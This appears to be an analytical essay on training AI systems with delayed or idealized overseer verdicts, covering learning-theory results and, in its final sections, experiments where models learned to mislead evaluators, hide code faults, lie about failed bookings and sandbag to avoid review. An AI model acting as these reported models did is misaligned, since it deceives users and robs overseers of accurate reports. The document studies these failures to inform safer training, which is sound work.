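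In a recent proposal called extrapolated reward, overseers rate a system's answers in the ordinary way, then review them more carefully and may discover that an answer they liked was deceptive. They can recheck all the answers, some of them, or a different set. They repeat this several times, using more resources and thought on each pass. When the system is in use, it predicts the value the ratings would approach if the passes continued forever, and acts on that prediction.

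Suppose three passes over a summary of some medical research give it 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. The rating fell by 0.10 and then by 0.05. Here are two ways it could go on:

| | Next four falls | After ten falls | In the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each fall is half the previous one | 0.025, 0.013, 0.006, 0.003 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The $n$th fall is $0.10/n$ | 0.033, 0.025, 0.020, 0.017 | 0.61 | 0, after about 4,500 falls |

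Both patterns fit the three ratings exactly. In the second, each drop is smaller than the last, but their sum grows without bound, so the rating keeps falling until it reaches the bottom of the scale. To choose 0.70, the system has to assume that the revisions it hasn't seen follow a particular pattern.

It also depends on the fourth pass being like the first three. Perhaps overseers checked the reasoning more carefully in each of the first three passes, but only in the fourth does anyone ask for the original data and find that the trial never took place. No smooth curve through 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75 would predict the resulting drop. A more careful rating also isn't always closer to the limit, as the review of the pension advice may have shown.

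A trainer can partly test this proposal by showing the system the first three of four passes the overseers have made and scoring its prediction of the fourth. A system that does well has learned something about how scrutiny changes ratings. But this tests only one more pass, and the proposal relies on infinitely many. There may also be very little change to learn from, since Evans and colleagues found that people's slow judgments mostly stayed close to their quick ones.

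### Which ideal conditions?

Even someone who could compute any hypothetical verdict exactly would still have to decide which one to compute. Suppose an AI assistant has to give a patient a bad test result. The verdict could come from an idealized judge who is especially calm or from one who is especially good at imagining the patient's fear, with both knowing every fact.

| | Tell the patient everything now | Tell the patient in stages | Hide the result |
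| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm judge | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Judge who imagines the fear vividly | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Firth's observer has both qualities, but having both doesn't determine how much the calm should reduce the fear. If the two verdicts count equally, telling everything now scores 0.75 and telling in stages scores 0.70. If the second judge's verdict counts for more than 60%, telling in stages scores higher. No further fact about the patient settles the weighting. Whoever chooses the ideal conditions must therefore already make the kind of value judgment those conditions were supposed to provide.

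One reply is to let the overseers choose how they are idealized. Yudkowsky includes this in his definition, which extrapolates people "as we wish that extrapolated". But overseers may disagree about the procedure as much as they do about the patient, and they may choose badly. We could ask what procedure they would choose if they were better informed, but then we would need a procedure for informing them, and choosing that one raises the same problem. We also can't accept every procedure that people approve of after going through it, because Bob, whose AI system can turn him into a conspiracy theorist, would approve of the process once it had converted him.

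A more promising reply is to improve the conditions in small steps. The overseers first remove obvious problems such as tiredness, haste and missing documents. In that slightly better state, they decide on the next improvement, and so on. People who are still similar to those at the previous stage approve each new stage in advance. I expect most people would accept the first few steps. Later steps are harder to accept, and even an early one can shift the balance between a person's conflicting wishes.

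The trainer could instead use only the verdicts on which different idealizations agree. Both judges rank hiding the result last, so training can discourage it with some confidence. Where the judges disagree, the system either gets no reward for preferring one option over the other or asks a person. This leaves many questions unanswered, probably including the most difficult ones. But leaving some comparisons unrewarded may do less harm than settling them by choosing a judge arbitrarily.

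### Does the order of the arguments matter?

The two reviewers who read the pension provider's documents in opposite orders settled at 0.3 and 0.7. Full information wouldn't necessarily have helped them, because both had read everything. If an idealized judge would also be swayed by reading order, "what the judge would conclude" doesn't specify a single verdict.

In market making, the adversary decides the order of the arguments, since it always starts with whichever one moves the forecast most. If a judge gives lasting weight to first impressions, the verdict will partly depend on which argument was the most dramatic. Hubinger hopes that misleading arguments won't affect the final answer, because if another argument exists that would correct the judge's mistake, the adversary will eventually find and use it. This requires the judge to be able to recover fully from being misled.

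The adversary might also always be able to say something that changes the judge's answer, in which case the forecast would have no stable value to settle on. The commenter who raised this possibility thought it likely. Such a judge resembles Alice, who keeps changing her mind about fast food. A session would still end when the trainer runs out of time, and the predictor would learn to forecast what the judge thought at that moment, but the judge's opinion would then depend more on the time limit than on the advice.

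Some researchers are more optimistic. *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* describes a group who often argue that it shouldn't matter who builds a powerful AI if they do the job correctly, because good reflection should reach the same conclusions whatever path it takes. People who reason badly in different ways might well come to agree as they correct their mistakes. There is good reason to expect this on matters of fact, since everyone is correcting their beliefs against the same facts, but on matters of value it is mostly a hope.

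A trainer can at least test whether order affects the verdict by giving the same material, in random orders, to many judges or many copies of a simulated judge and comparing their final verdicts. If the verdicts range from 0.3 to 0.7, there is no single idealized verdict to train on. If they are all near 0.6, that is encouraging, although longer reflection or different material might still lead the judges to different verdicts.

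### Why should anyone defer to the idealized judge?

Fred has an obvious reason to accept that box B is the one he wants, because he wants a diamond and his better-informed self disagrees with him only about where it is. It is much less clear that he should defer to a version of himself that has thought for ten thousand years and now wants something he finds pointless. That version may have seen something important that Fred has missed, or it may have changed so much that its wishes are no more relevant to him than a stranger's. Fred can't tell which, because he couldn't follow the explanation.

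This matters in training because the reward affects people as they actually are. Suppose the prediction is that the owner of the small firm would, after ideal reflection, give her staff's pension money to a cause she now dislikes, and she objects. If the idealized verdict defines the reward, her objection counts only as evidence that she hasn't reflected enough, and the system is rewarded for overriding her. Yudkowsky wrote that one person shouldn't claim to act on another's volition past the point where the other would readily agree, because we extrapolate unreliably and are too fond of interfering for people's own good. He thought different precautions apply to an AI. But a predictor trained on finite reflection also extrapolates unreliably, so his reason for restraint seems to apply to it as well.

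His asymmetry between acting and holding back answers part of the objection. Under it, a report about the owner's distant wishes could fairly easily justify stopping her from doing something she would regret. The extrapolation would have to be much more predictable and coherent to justify moving the pension money for reasons she can't understand, but the asymmetry doesn't rule out overriding her in this way.

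Restraint is also warranted when people haven't made up their minds. A forecast of what someone would conclude assumes that the conclusion is already implicit in them, as a total is implicit in a list of numbers. That may often be true, but a firm's owner who is torn between generous pensions and higher wages might have no settled answer, and might choose either one depending on whom she talks to next month. A system that acts on the likelier answer has then made the decision for her. Yudkowsky himself says the AI should leave options open where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't made yet.

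Overseers could instead treat the prediction of their idealized verdict as advice. The predictor would output the verdict they would probably reach after more thought, along with arguments likely to persuade them. They would consider both and decide whether to revise their current verdict. The reward would be the verdict they actually hold, so the prediction could change it only if they were convinced.

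## Can any learner converge when no verdict is final?

A learner can converge on the right answer without anyone ever knowing that it has. But usually no one can give a date after which its answers are safe to rely on. The theorems that guarantee good forecasts on new cases also depend on something that nobody will later withdraw.

### Answers that may change finitely often

A problem is decidable if some algorithm always stops with the right answer after a finite time. Two papers in the same 1965 issue of the Journal of Symbolic Logic relaxed this definition. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that guess endlessly. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, after some finite point, it always repeats the same correct guess. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, let a machine change its answer any finite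 number of times and dropped the requirement that anyone can tell when it has finished. He noted that even when the machine has reached the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer".

The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. But the problem is easy to solve in the limit, meaning that the answer may change but must eventually stay correct. A learner can run the program one step per day, answering "doesn't halt" until it stops and "halts" from then on. If the program stops on day 4,000, the first 3,999 answers are wrong and all the later ones are right. If it never stops, every answer is right.

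As in the raven inquiry, nothing signals that the guesses have changed for the last time, but here we can prove that no method could provide that signal. If someone could compute, for any program, a date by which the guesses have stopped changing, they could run the program until that date and read off the answer. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Putnam also considered machines with a fixed limit on the number of times they can change their answer. The halting guesser needs only one change. Such a limit makes an answer final once the machine has used up its changes, but it doesn't set a date by which that must happen. If overseers promised to revise each verdict at most twice, a verdict they had revised once might still change at any time, or never.

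### Questions that never settle

Putnam proved that his method solves exactly the problems that an ordinary algorithm could decide if it could look up answers to the halting problem. This is a large class of problems, but it excludes some sensible questions.

A reviewer must judge whether engineers will eventually repair every fault that a coding assistant causes. Even with an accurate daily list of faults and repairs, and the freedom to change the answer at any time, no reviewer can be guaranteed to settle on the right answer. At first there is one open fault. If nobody ever repairs it, the right answer is "no", so a reliable reviewer must eventually answer "no". The engineers then repair it, and no new fault appears until the reviewer switches to "yes", as a reliable reviewer eventually must if no more faults appear. Then another fault appears and stays open until the reviewer switches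 back to "no". If this goes on forever, the engineers repair every fault, so the right answer is "yes", but the reviewer answers "no" infinitely often.

So verdicts can fail to settle even when the evidence is accurate and the question has a right answer. Alice's changing wishes about fast food are a different case, because there might be no fact for her to settle on.

Mathematically, a second limit solves the problem. For each number $m$, the first limit determines whether the engineers will repair every fault from the first $m$ days. The answer starts at "no" and changes to "yes" at most once. The second limit is taken as $m$ grows. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that every function definable in arithmetic can be obtained with a finite number of nested limits. This doesn't help an overseer much, because the first limit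 takes forever and the second needs its results.

When the verdicts on an action eventually settle, a learner that simply copies the latest verdict converges to the limit verdict. This works for any action that has already been judged. But a system has to choose its next action before anyone has judged it, so it has to learn from older cases how to forecast the verdict.

### Forecasting with ever-longer delays

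Garrabrant and colleagues studied this kind of learning in their work on unbounded delays. In their model, a learner predicts each outcome in an endless sequence, and occasional observations reveal some of the earlier outcomes. The learner tries to work out which forecasters in a pool to follow.

The usual measure of success is regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best forecaster in the pool. A learner is consistent if its expected regret per prediction shrinks to zero. Standard methods achieve this when feedback is prompt. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that no learner can achieve it here, using the sequence of coins described earlier. Forecasters make one prediction about the first coin and ten times as many about each new coin as about the one before, all before seeing the new coin's result.

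The loss is the squared error. The coins are fair, so the best possible forecast is always 0.5, which loses 0.25 per prediction. Now add two gamblers to the pool. One always gives heads a probability of 1 and the other always gives it 0. Each loses 0.5 per prediction on average, twice as much as the optimal forecaster. But after four coins and 1,111 predictions, the total losses look like this:

| Forecaster | Fourth coin lands heads | Fourth coin lands tails |
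| --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 277.75 | 277.75 |
| Always heads | 0 to 111 | 1,000 to 1,111 |
| Always tails | 1,000 to 1,111 | 0 to 111 |

The ranges depend on the first three coins, which together account for only 111 predictions. Whichever way the fourth coin lands, one gambler has lost at most 111. The optimal forecaster's regret is therefore at least 166.75, or 15% of the largest possible loss. The fifth coin accounts for ten times as many predictions as the fourth, so the same thing happens again, and the average regret never vanishes.

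Other learners have the same problem. If a learner gives heads an average probability of 0.5 or less on the fourth coin and it lands heads, the learner loses at least 250 on that coin alone, while the heads gambler has lost at most 111 in total. The same goes for tails. To keep its regret low, a learner would have to favor the correct side on every coin, but because the coins are fair, it will fail to do so infinitely often.

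Something similar could easily happen with late verdicts. Suppose an AI system has sent ten thousand firms to the same pension provider. If the provider collapses in year nine, ten thousand verdicts turn negative at once. A trainer who ranks forecasters by total score will then favour whichever one was most pessimistic about everything, or the most optimistic one after a good decade.

The trainer could try to fix this by giving later predictions less weight, but would have to know how fast the delays grow to choose the right weights. A weight of $1/(10n)$ on the $n$th prediction makes each coin count about equally, but Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this fails if the forecasters make $10^{10^k}$ predictions about the $k$th coin.

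### Scoring forecasters on fewer predictions

Garrabrant and colleagues solve this by ignoring most of the data. To compare two forecasters, they find a prediction on which the two clearly disagree, wait until its outcome is known, and only then look for the next disagreement. Each test prediction is therefore made after the previous result is known. They call such a series of predictions an independent subsequence.

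With the coins, this leaves one prediction per coin. Over twenty coins, the optimal forecaster loses exactly 5 points, and the heads gambler loses one point for every tail, or 10 on average. The gambler loses less than the forecaster only if there are four tails or fewer, which has about a 0.6% chance of happening. As the number of coins grows, that chance shrinks towards zero.

The algorithm, EvOp, makes this comparison between every pair of forecasters and follows the one whose worst result against any rival is best. It gives forecasters further down the list a small handicap, which allows the list to be infinite. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if one forecaster in the pool makes the best possible predictions on some part of the sequence, EvOp's performance on that part converges to the same level, even if the rest of the sequence can't be predicted well. For example, a learner could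 do well on predictable questions about pension fees even if nobody can forecast the markets.

The disadvantage is that convergence can take a very long time. Twenty coins involve more than $10^{19}$ predictions. In general, let $g$ bound the delay before feedback and $h$ bound the time before two forecasters disagree. The waiting time is proportional to the number we get by starting from 1 and repeatedly applying $g$ and then $h$. Greater certainty requires more repetitions. If each repetition turns $n$ into $2^n$, the sequence runs 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next number has almost 20,000 digits. Garrabrant and colleagues write, "To call these bounds 'weak' is an understatement." They also don't show that EvOp finds the best forecaster in a pool where none is optimal.

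Limit verdicts raise a more basic difficulty. The theorem requires that everything the optimal forecaster predicts is almost certain to be revealed eventually, but a limit verdict never is. Even if overseers reached it years ago, no observation identifies it as the limit. EvOp would select a first disagreement, wait forever for the result and never get to a second.

A trainer can avoid this by forecasting a dated verdict, such as the rating on file after five years. Later revisions don't change what the rating was on that date, so the theorem can apply. But the system learns to forecast the five-year rating, and the theorem gives no reason to think that rating is close to the limit.

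### Prices that converge without a date

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to learn about mathematical questions whose answers never arrive. Its goal is to assign sensible probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and to improve them over time.

They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day a slow process publishes more theorems, and traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at the current prices. A trader's shares have a possible value for each way of making statements true or false that fits the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if its losses never exceed some fixed amount under any of these valuations, while its possible gains have no upper limit.

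The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader can exploit the market. A trader is efficient if the time it needs to choose its strategy for day $n$ grows no faster than some power of $n$. But *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, notes that this exact cut-off isn't crucial.

Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can meet the criterion. Their algorithm goes through a list of all efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines their orders into those of one large trader. Each day it searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most a tiny amount. Such prices exist because a trader's orders have to vary smoothly with the price. If the trader buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, there must be a price in between at which it does neither.

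The proof that prices converge uses arbitrage. Suppose the price of some statement kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60. A trader could buy one share at every low and sell it at every high, making at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than the price of one share. That trader would exploit the market, so the price can't keep swinging like this. The same argument works for any two prices, however close together, so the price must settle.

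The limiting price is 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. If the axioms neither prove nor refute a statement, its price still settles, strictly between 0 and 1. That price is a mathematical analogue of a limit verdict that nobody ever confirms. The criterion doesn't determine exactly where such a price settles, so the result may depend partly on the market's design.

The prices can also reflect patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. For each input $n$, running the program would prove that the output is one of these three, but the run may be impractically long. The price of the $n$th statement on day $n$ still approaches 1 as $n$ grows. A trainer would like something similar for late verdicts, where the system learns from old cases what overseers will conclude about new ones.

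But when can we trust a price? Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no general rule for this is computable. Suppose we had a rule that took a statement and a tolerance, and gave a date after which the price of the statement, if it was provable, would always be within that tolerance of 1. We could then find out whether any statement is provable by running two searches at once:

1. Look for a proof.
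2. Look for a tolerance, and a day after the corresponding date, for which the price is outside the tolerance.

If the statement is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, its price settles somewhere below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together, the searches would decide whether any statement is provable, which no algorithm can do for a theory rich enough to describe computer programs. So no computable timetable can always show when a price is close to its final value. A price of 0.97 today might be on its way to 1 or to 0.6.

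The problem with the coins also arises here. Garrabrant and colleagues describe clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the statements in each cluster are either all true or all false. If nobody can predict a cluster, 50% is a reasonable price for each statement in it. But after a billion true statements in a row, a record of 50% prices looks very inaccurate. On such sequences, they can guarantee that the average error shrinks to zero only for selections of statements where a fast program can work out the earlier results before the next price is due. EvOp similarly waits for one result before making its next comparison.

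The market in Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm can handle questions that never resolve, but not retractions, because theorems stay published once they appear. Overseers may withdraw a report of a backdoor after the market has paid out on it, in which case the market will have rewarded bets on a mistaken report. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider their algorithm impractical, because it uses computing resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

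### Objectives that no finite history settles

A trained system also has to act, and Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, worked out which objectives a reinforcement learner can be guaranteed to master after finite experience. They expressed these objectives in linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for describing endless sequences of events, with operators such as "next", "eventually" and "always". The objective for a robot that has to swing up a pendulum and then balance it might be "eventually always up".

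An objective is finitary if there is a fixed number of steps after which every history has either met or failed it. "Keep the pole up for 100 steps" is finitary. "Eventually reach the goal" isn't, because a robot that hasn't reached the goal after a million steps may still get there. "Always keep the pole up" isn't either, since the pole might still fall after any number of steps.

Yang and colleagues consider a guarantee called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". After a limited number of trials, the learner must, with probability at least $1-\delta$, produce a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible one. The limit may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$, the objective and the size of the environment, but not on the environment's unknown probabilities. They prove that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary.

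Their counterexample has a starting state and two actions. The first action leads to a good state with probability $p$, and the second leads to a bad state with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The objective is to reach the good state eventually, and the agent can't leave the bad one. Always choosing the first action is certain to succeed eventually, while always choosing the second never succeeds. But the agent can't tell the two actions apart until one of them moves it out of the starting state.

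The chance that nothing happens in $N$ trials is at least $(1-p)^N$. In that case the agent can only guess, and in at least one of the two possible environments it will guess wrong at least half the time. To keep the chance of failure below $\delta$ in both, it needs

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-p)^N \le \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For a 10% chance of failure, this gives:

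| Chance that a trial is informative | Trials needed, at least |
| --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 16 |
| 1 in 100 | 161 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,609 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1.6 million |

The agent doesn't know $p$, so no number of trials is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they ran existing algorithms with values of $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of trials needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as $p$ fell.

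An agent that kept trying would still succeed in this example. As long as $p$ is above zero, something will eventually happen that shows which action is right. As with the halting problem, the agent can settle on the right answer, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

The objective "the overseers' rating eventually stays above 0.5" has the same form as the pendulum objective, and no finite record of ratings is enough to determine whether it has been met. Two ways of writing code might look equally good until an audit finds evidence of which is better. If each audit has a one in a million chance of finding it, a trainer who runs a thousand audits will probably find no such evidence, and won't be able to tell whether the chance was one in a million or zero.

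Yang and colleagues list four ways to get round the theorem, and each has a counterpart for late verdicts:

- Choose a finitary objective. "The rating is above 0.5 at the end of year two" qualifies, at the price of ignoring year three.
- Know more about the environment. If every decisive fault has at least a one in a thousand chance of surfacing in each audit, the trainer can work out how many audits are enough. For a new kind of system, this knowledge may be hard to come by.
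- Accept whatever accuracy the data allow. One algorithm of this kind reports an error bound along with its policy, but the bound can be 1, which rules out nothing.
- Soften the objective, for instance by discounting distant events. Yang and colleagues conjecture that some softened versions are learnable at any fixed setting. As the setting approaches its limit, the learned policy becomes optimal for the original objective.

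A trainer can therefore have a guarantee about a dated or discounted verdict. For the limit verdict itself, the trainer also needs some assumption about how late the surprises can come, and the verdicts collected so far can't prove that assumption. (Practical substitutes for a late verdict may still work well without any such guarantee.)

### When the forecast changes the verdict

Most of these theorems also assume that the learner can't affect the truth it is trying to learn. Whether a program halts doesn't depend on anyone's guess. In the work on delays, the forecasts don't affect the probabilities of the outcomes or of when they are revealed. The agent in the temporal-logic example can move around its environment, but it can't change the transition probabilities or which states count as good. Logical induction is an exception because its theorems also cover statements about the market's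 own prices, whose truth the market can affect.

Overseers can read a system's forecasts and arguments, so a forecast may alter their verdict even if the system has no interest in steering them (agents that do are a separate problem). Suppose overseers would settle on 0.3 if left alone, but move halfway towards any forecast they see. A forecast of 0.8 brings them to 0.55. If the system learns from this and forecasts 0.55 for the next case of the same kind, they settle on 0.425. As this repeats, the forecasts gradually approach 0.3, the only value at which the forecast and the verdict agree.

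An accurate forecast may not exist if overseers react against the forecast itself. If they approve of an action exactly when the forecast probability of approval is below 50%, any definite forecast is wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a similar case, a statement that is true if and only if its own market price is below 50 cents. Their market can still reach a stable price because traders aren't allowed to switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

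If overseers defer completely to the system, every forecast it makes is accurate because they settle on whatever it predicts. The forecast error is zero whether the system predicts 0.2 or 0.9, so further training on that error won't move it from one to the other.

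## How can an agent profit from the gap between today's verdict and the eventual one?

A forecast can shift the overseers' verdict even when nothing in training favours shifting it, but training often does. A system gets more reward if it finds actions that the overseers overrate when they set the reward, or if it changes the people who will judge it later. Which of these yields more reward depends on how much each verdict counts in training.

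### What the weights decide

Suppose that overseers judge every action three times. Training then pushes up a weighted sum of their verdicts,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[w_0 e_0 + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and the weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

Ordinary RLHF puts all the weight on $e_0$, while the shopping experiments with hindsight put it all on a later verdict. With retroactive relabelling, the weights depend on how the trainer makes corrections. Training on each verdict as it arrives, without taking back the earlier updates, weights the three verdicts roughly equally. Applying only the differences puts all the weight on the latest verdict, because $e_0 + (e_1 - e_0) + (e_2 - e_1) = e_2$. (This is only approximate once other updates have changed the model.)

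Three invented policies each get three scores over time. A candid one gets 0.6 every time. A flattering one gets 0.9 at first, then 0.4 and 0.2 as people discover what it left out. The third puts some of its effort into winning over the later judges, so it starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.8 and 0.9.

| Weights on $e_0$, $e_1$, $e_2$ | Candid | Flattering | Wins over later judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
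| 1, 0, 0 | 0.60 | **0.90** | 0.50 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | **0.80** |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | **0.90** |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.60 | **0.73** | 0.60 |
| 0.6, 0, 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.62 | **0.66** |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.60 | 0.50 | **0.73** |

The candid policy never comes first, and no other choice of weights would help it. To prove this, imagine an agent that rolls a die before each task and follows the flattering policy one time in three and the third policy otherwise. Its average verdicts are

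$$\tfrac{0.9 + 2(0.5)}{3} \approx 0.633, \qquad \tfrac{0.4 + 2(0.8)}{3} \approx 0.667, \qquad \tfrac{0.2 + 2(0.9)}{3} \approx 0.667.$$

All three are at least 0.633, so any weighted average of them is too. The die-roller's score is an average of the scores of the two policies it mixes, so at least one of those two must score 0.633 or more. The candid policy always scores exactly 0.6, so at least one of the two always scores higher.

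The proof depends on the size of the exploits. If the flattering policy scored only 0.7 at first, weights of 0.76 on the first verdict and 0.24 on the last would make honesty the best policy, with a score of 0.600 against 0.580 and 0.596 for the dishonest policies. So a trainer can sometimes find weights that favour honesty, but the margin here is thin, and the trainer has to know how much each kind of dishonesty would score.

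### Exploiting the gap and moving the limit

If we treat the third verdict as the limit, the gap for the flattering policy's first verdict is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The overseers later discovered their error, so a trainer who waits can measure it.

The third policy leaves a very different record. Its first verdict has a gap of −0.4, so it looks like good work that people underrated at first. A careful code restructuring that takes a year to show its benefits would leave the same kind of record. A trainer who used the third verdict would measure a gap of zero.

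To see the damage, the trainer would need to know what the later judges would have concluded if the agent had not influenced them. If that verdict would have been 0.3, the agent has moved the limit by 0.6, but the files don't contain the 0.3 because nobody ever reached that verdict.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how an evaluator's state of mind develops under a policy with how it would have developed if the system had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes that development. The definition deliberately covers good influence as well as bad. For example, an agent that shows a reviewer a document she had overlooked also changes the eventual verdict, and we would usually want it to.

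Two of their examples show why changing the weights tends to replace one problem with another. A recommender system that looks only one step ahead favors clickbait, which gets more engagement now but makes people trust the recommendations less later. Counting the later disappointment removes that preference, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons.

Looking further ahead does the opposite with Bob, whose rating of conspiracy videos changes from −100 to +100 once he has seen one. If each video counts as Bob rates it at the time, showing him two breaks even and showing him three earns 100. If his final rating applies to every video, including the first, showing him just one earns 100. Carroll and colleagues call this last objective "carte blanche" for influence. They see standard RLHF as close to it, since people rate an answer only after reading it, and the answer may already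 have changed their minds. On this view, even $e_0$ comes from a judge the agent has had a chance to influence.

### Pleasing the present evaluator

The simplest exploit requires only that the first verdict carry weight, and it has the strongest evidence behind it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether standard training widens the gap between hurried and careful judgments. It used two tasks for which unhurried people had already established what was correct. In one, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program, and about 34 tests determined whether the program worked.

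Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and ten students of computing or electronics, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes per answer and the students ten minutes per program. Both groups judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
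| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The evaluators kept up their effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on correctness itself, the model got more answers right and misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than RLHF in general.

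The first row suggests that giving raters more time may not fix this. Its reward model learned from people with no time limit, yet the trained model still became much better at defending wrong answers. Its arguments became more consistent and its invented statistics more convincing. The reward model may also have added mistakes of its own.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) went further by training a chatbot on approval from its users, played by a language model that gave a thumbs up or down. In one setting, these simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as returning to drug use, and approved of replies that encouraged it. The chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, already had safety training, but it learned to encourage such desires within a few rounds of training.

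Most real users probably wouldn't reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of users who did. Even when that share was only 2%, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from the information it had about their characters. It encouraged them and gave everyone else suitable advice. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either.

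Williams and colleagues had no real users, but Wen and colleagues showed a milder effect on real people, so the two studies complement each other. Both used small models that are now well out of date. Newer models are far more capable, which makes them more likely to be right but also more convincing when they are wrong, so the old percentages are weak evidence of the size of the effect today.

### Choosing faults that surface late

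An agent can also do work whose faults are discovered only after the agent has been rewarded. Wen and colleagues found something close to this in models that write programs. Before RLHF, a wrong program typically failed the first test that an evaluator wrote. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, although the model had never seen them. In one comparison, the program written after RLHF passed the evaluator's tests and the one written before it did not, even though the later program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%.

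Training had moved the faults to inputs that a person with ten minutes to check doesn't try. In real use, they would surface when a customer entered an unusually large number, perhaps months later. This delay is a side effect, because the experiment rewarded passing two simple tests and the reward didn't depend on time.

If a trainer counted every unresolved case as sound, as in the earlier comparison of coding faults, an agent would get more reward for faults that take longer to surface. But no experiment described here gave a model a choice between faults that surface quickly and slowly to see which it learned to prefer, so this is still a theoretical argument.

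### Preventing or postponing the review

If nobody ever reviews an action, the first verdict stands. If the flattering policy could block both later reviews, all three of its verdicts would be 0.9, and no policy in the example would beat it, however the verdicts are weighted. The limit would also be 0.9, so the gap would be zero. Blocking a review permanently therefore changes the limit without changing anyone's mind, while postponing it only keeps the flattering verdict in use for longer.

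Something like this happened in one of Williams and colleagues' settings. A chatbot tried to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed where the user couldn't see it. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, even though the user would soon find out that it hadn't.

Williams and colleagues then had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful-looking conversations before training. The chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to talk people out of travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Someone who stays at home never discovers that the booking failed, so the attempt to suppress the lie had produced a behaviour that was harder to detect.

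The programming experiment showed similar signs. After RLHF, the model's wrong programs had fewer separate, named parts and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow the logic fell back on writing tests, which the programs tended to pass.

A later review did not affect training in either case. The models learned to avoid an immediate bad rating, which happened to make a later one less likely. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence from several companies, including a more deliberate example from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid attracting a review. This one documented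 case shows that a capable model can reason this way, but not how often models do.

### Accepting a low verdict now

An agent can exploit the gap by accepting a poor first verdict and later bringing about a revision its work doesn't deserve. Cotra, for example, argues that a system would accept low rewards on the way to controlling the record. Accepting a poor first verdict is useful, however, when the work deserves a better one later.

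The experiments provide almost no evidence on whether models learn to accept a lower rating now to earn higher ones later. Williams and colleagues mostly trained over one or two exchanges. They also tried up to ten, which in principle made this trade possible, but training was too unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. They blame their optimisation method and think better methods would make manipulation more effective, so their result is weak evidence that models won't learn to do this. The Mythos case is a partial exception because the model accepted a lower score, but it did so to protect its existing result rather than to earn a higher verdict later.

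### Shaping the later judge

Once later verdicts carry enough weight, the most profitable policy in the example is to win over the later judges. Williams and colleagues simulated a small version of this. For example, a user who had never smoked asked a chatbot whether to try it. The chatbot replied, the user decided, and the consequences affected how the user rated the rest of the conversation. Simulated users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and users went ahead much more often.

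The essential feature is that the advice changed the condition of the person who later judged it. Williams and colleagues call the set-up unrealistic because going ahead always made the simulated user happier. They suggest that a chatbot could get the same benefit from real people by encouraging only those likely to enjoy themselves in the short term.

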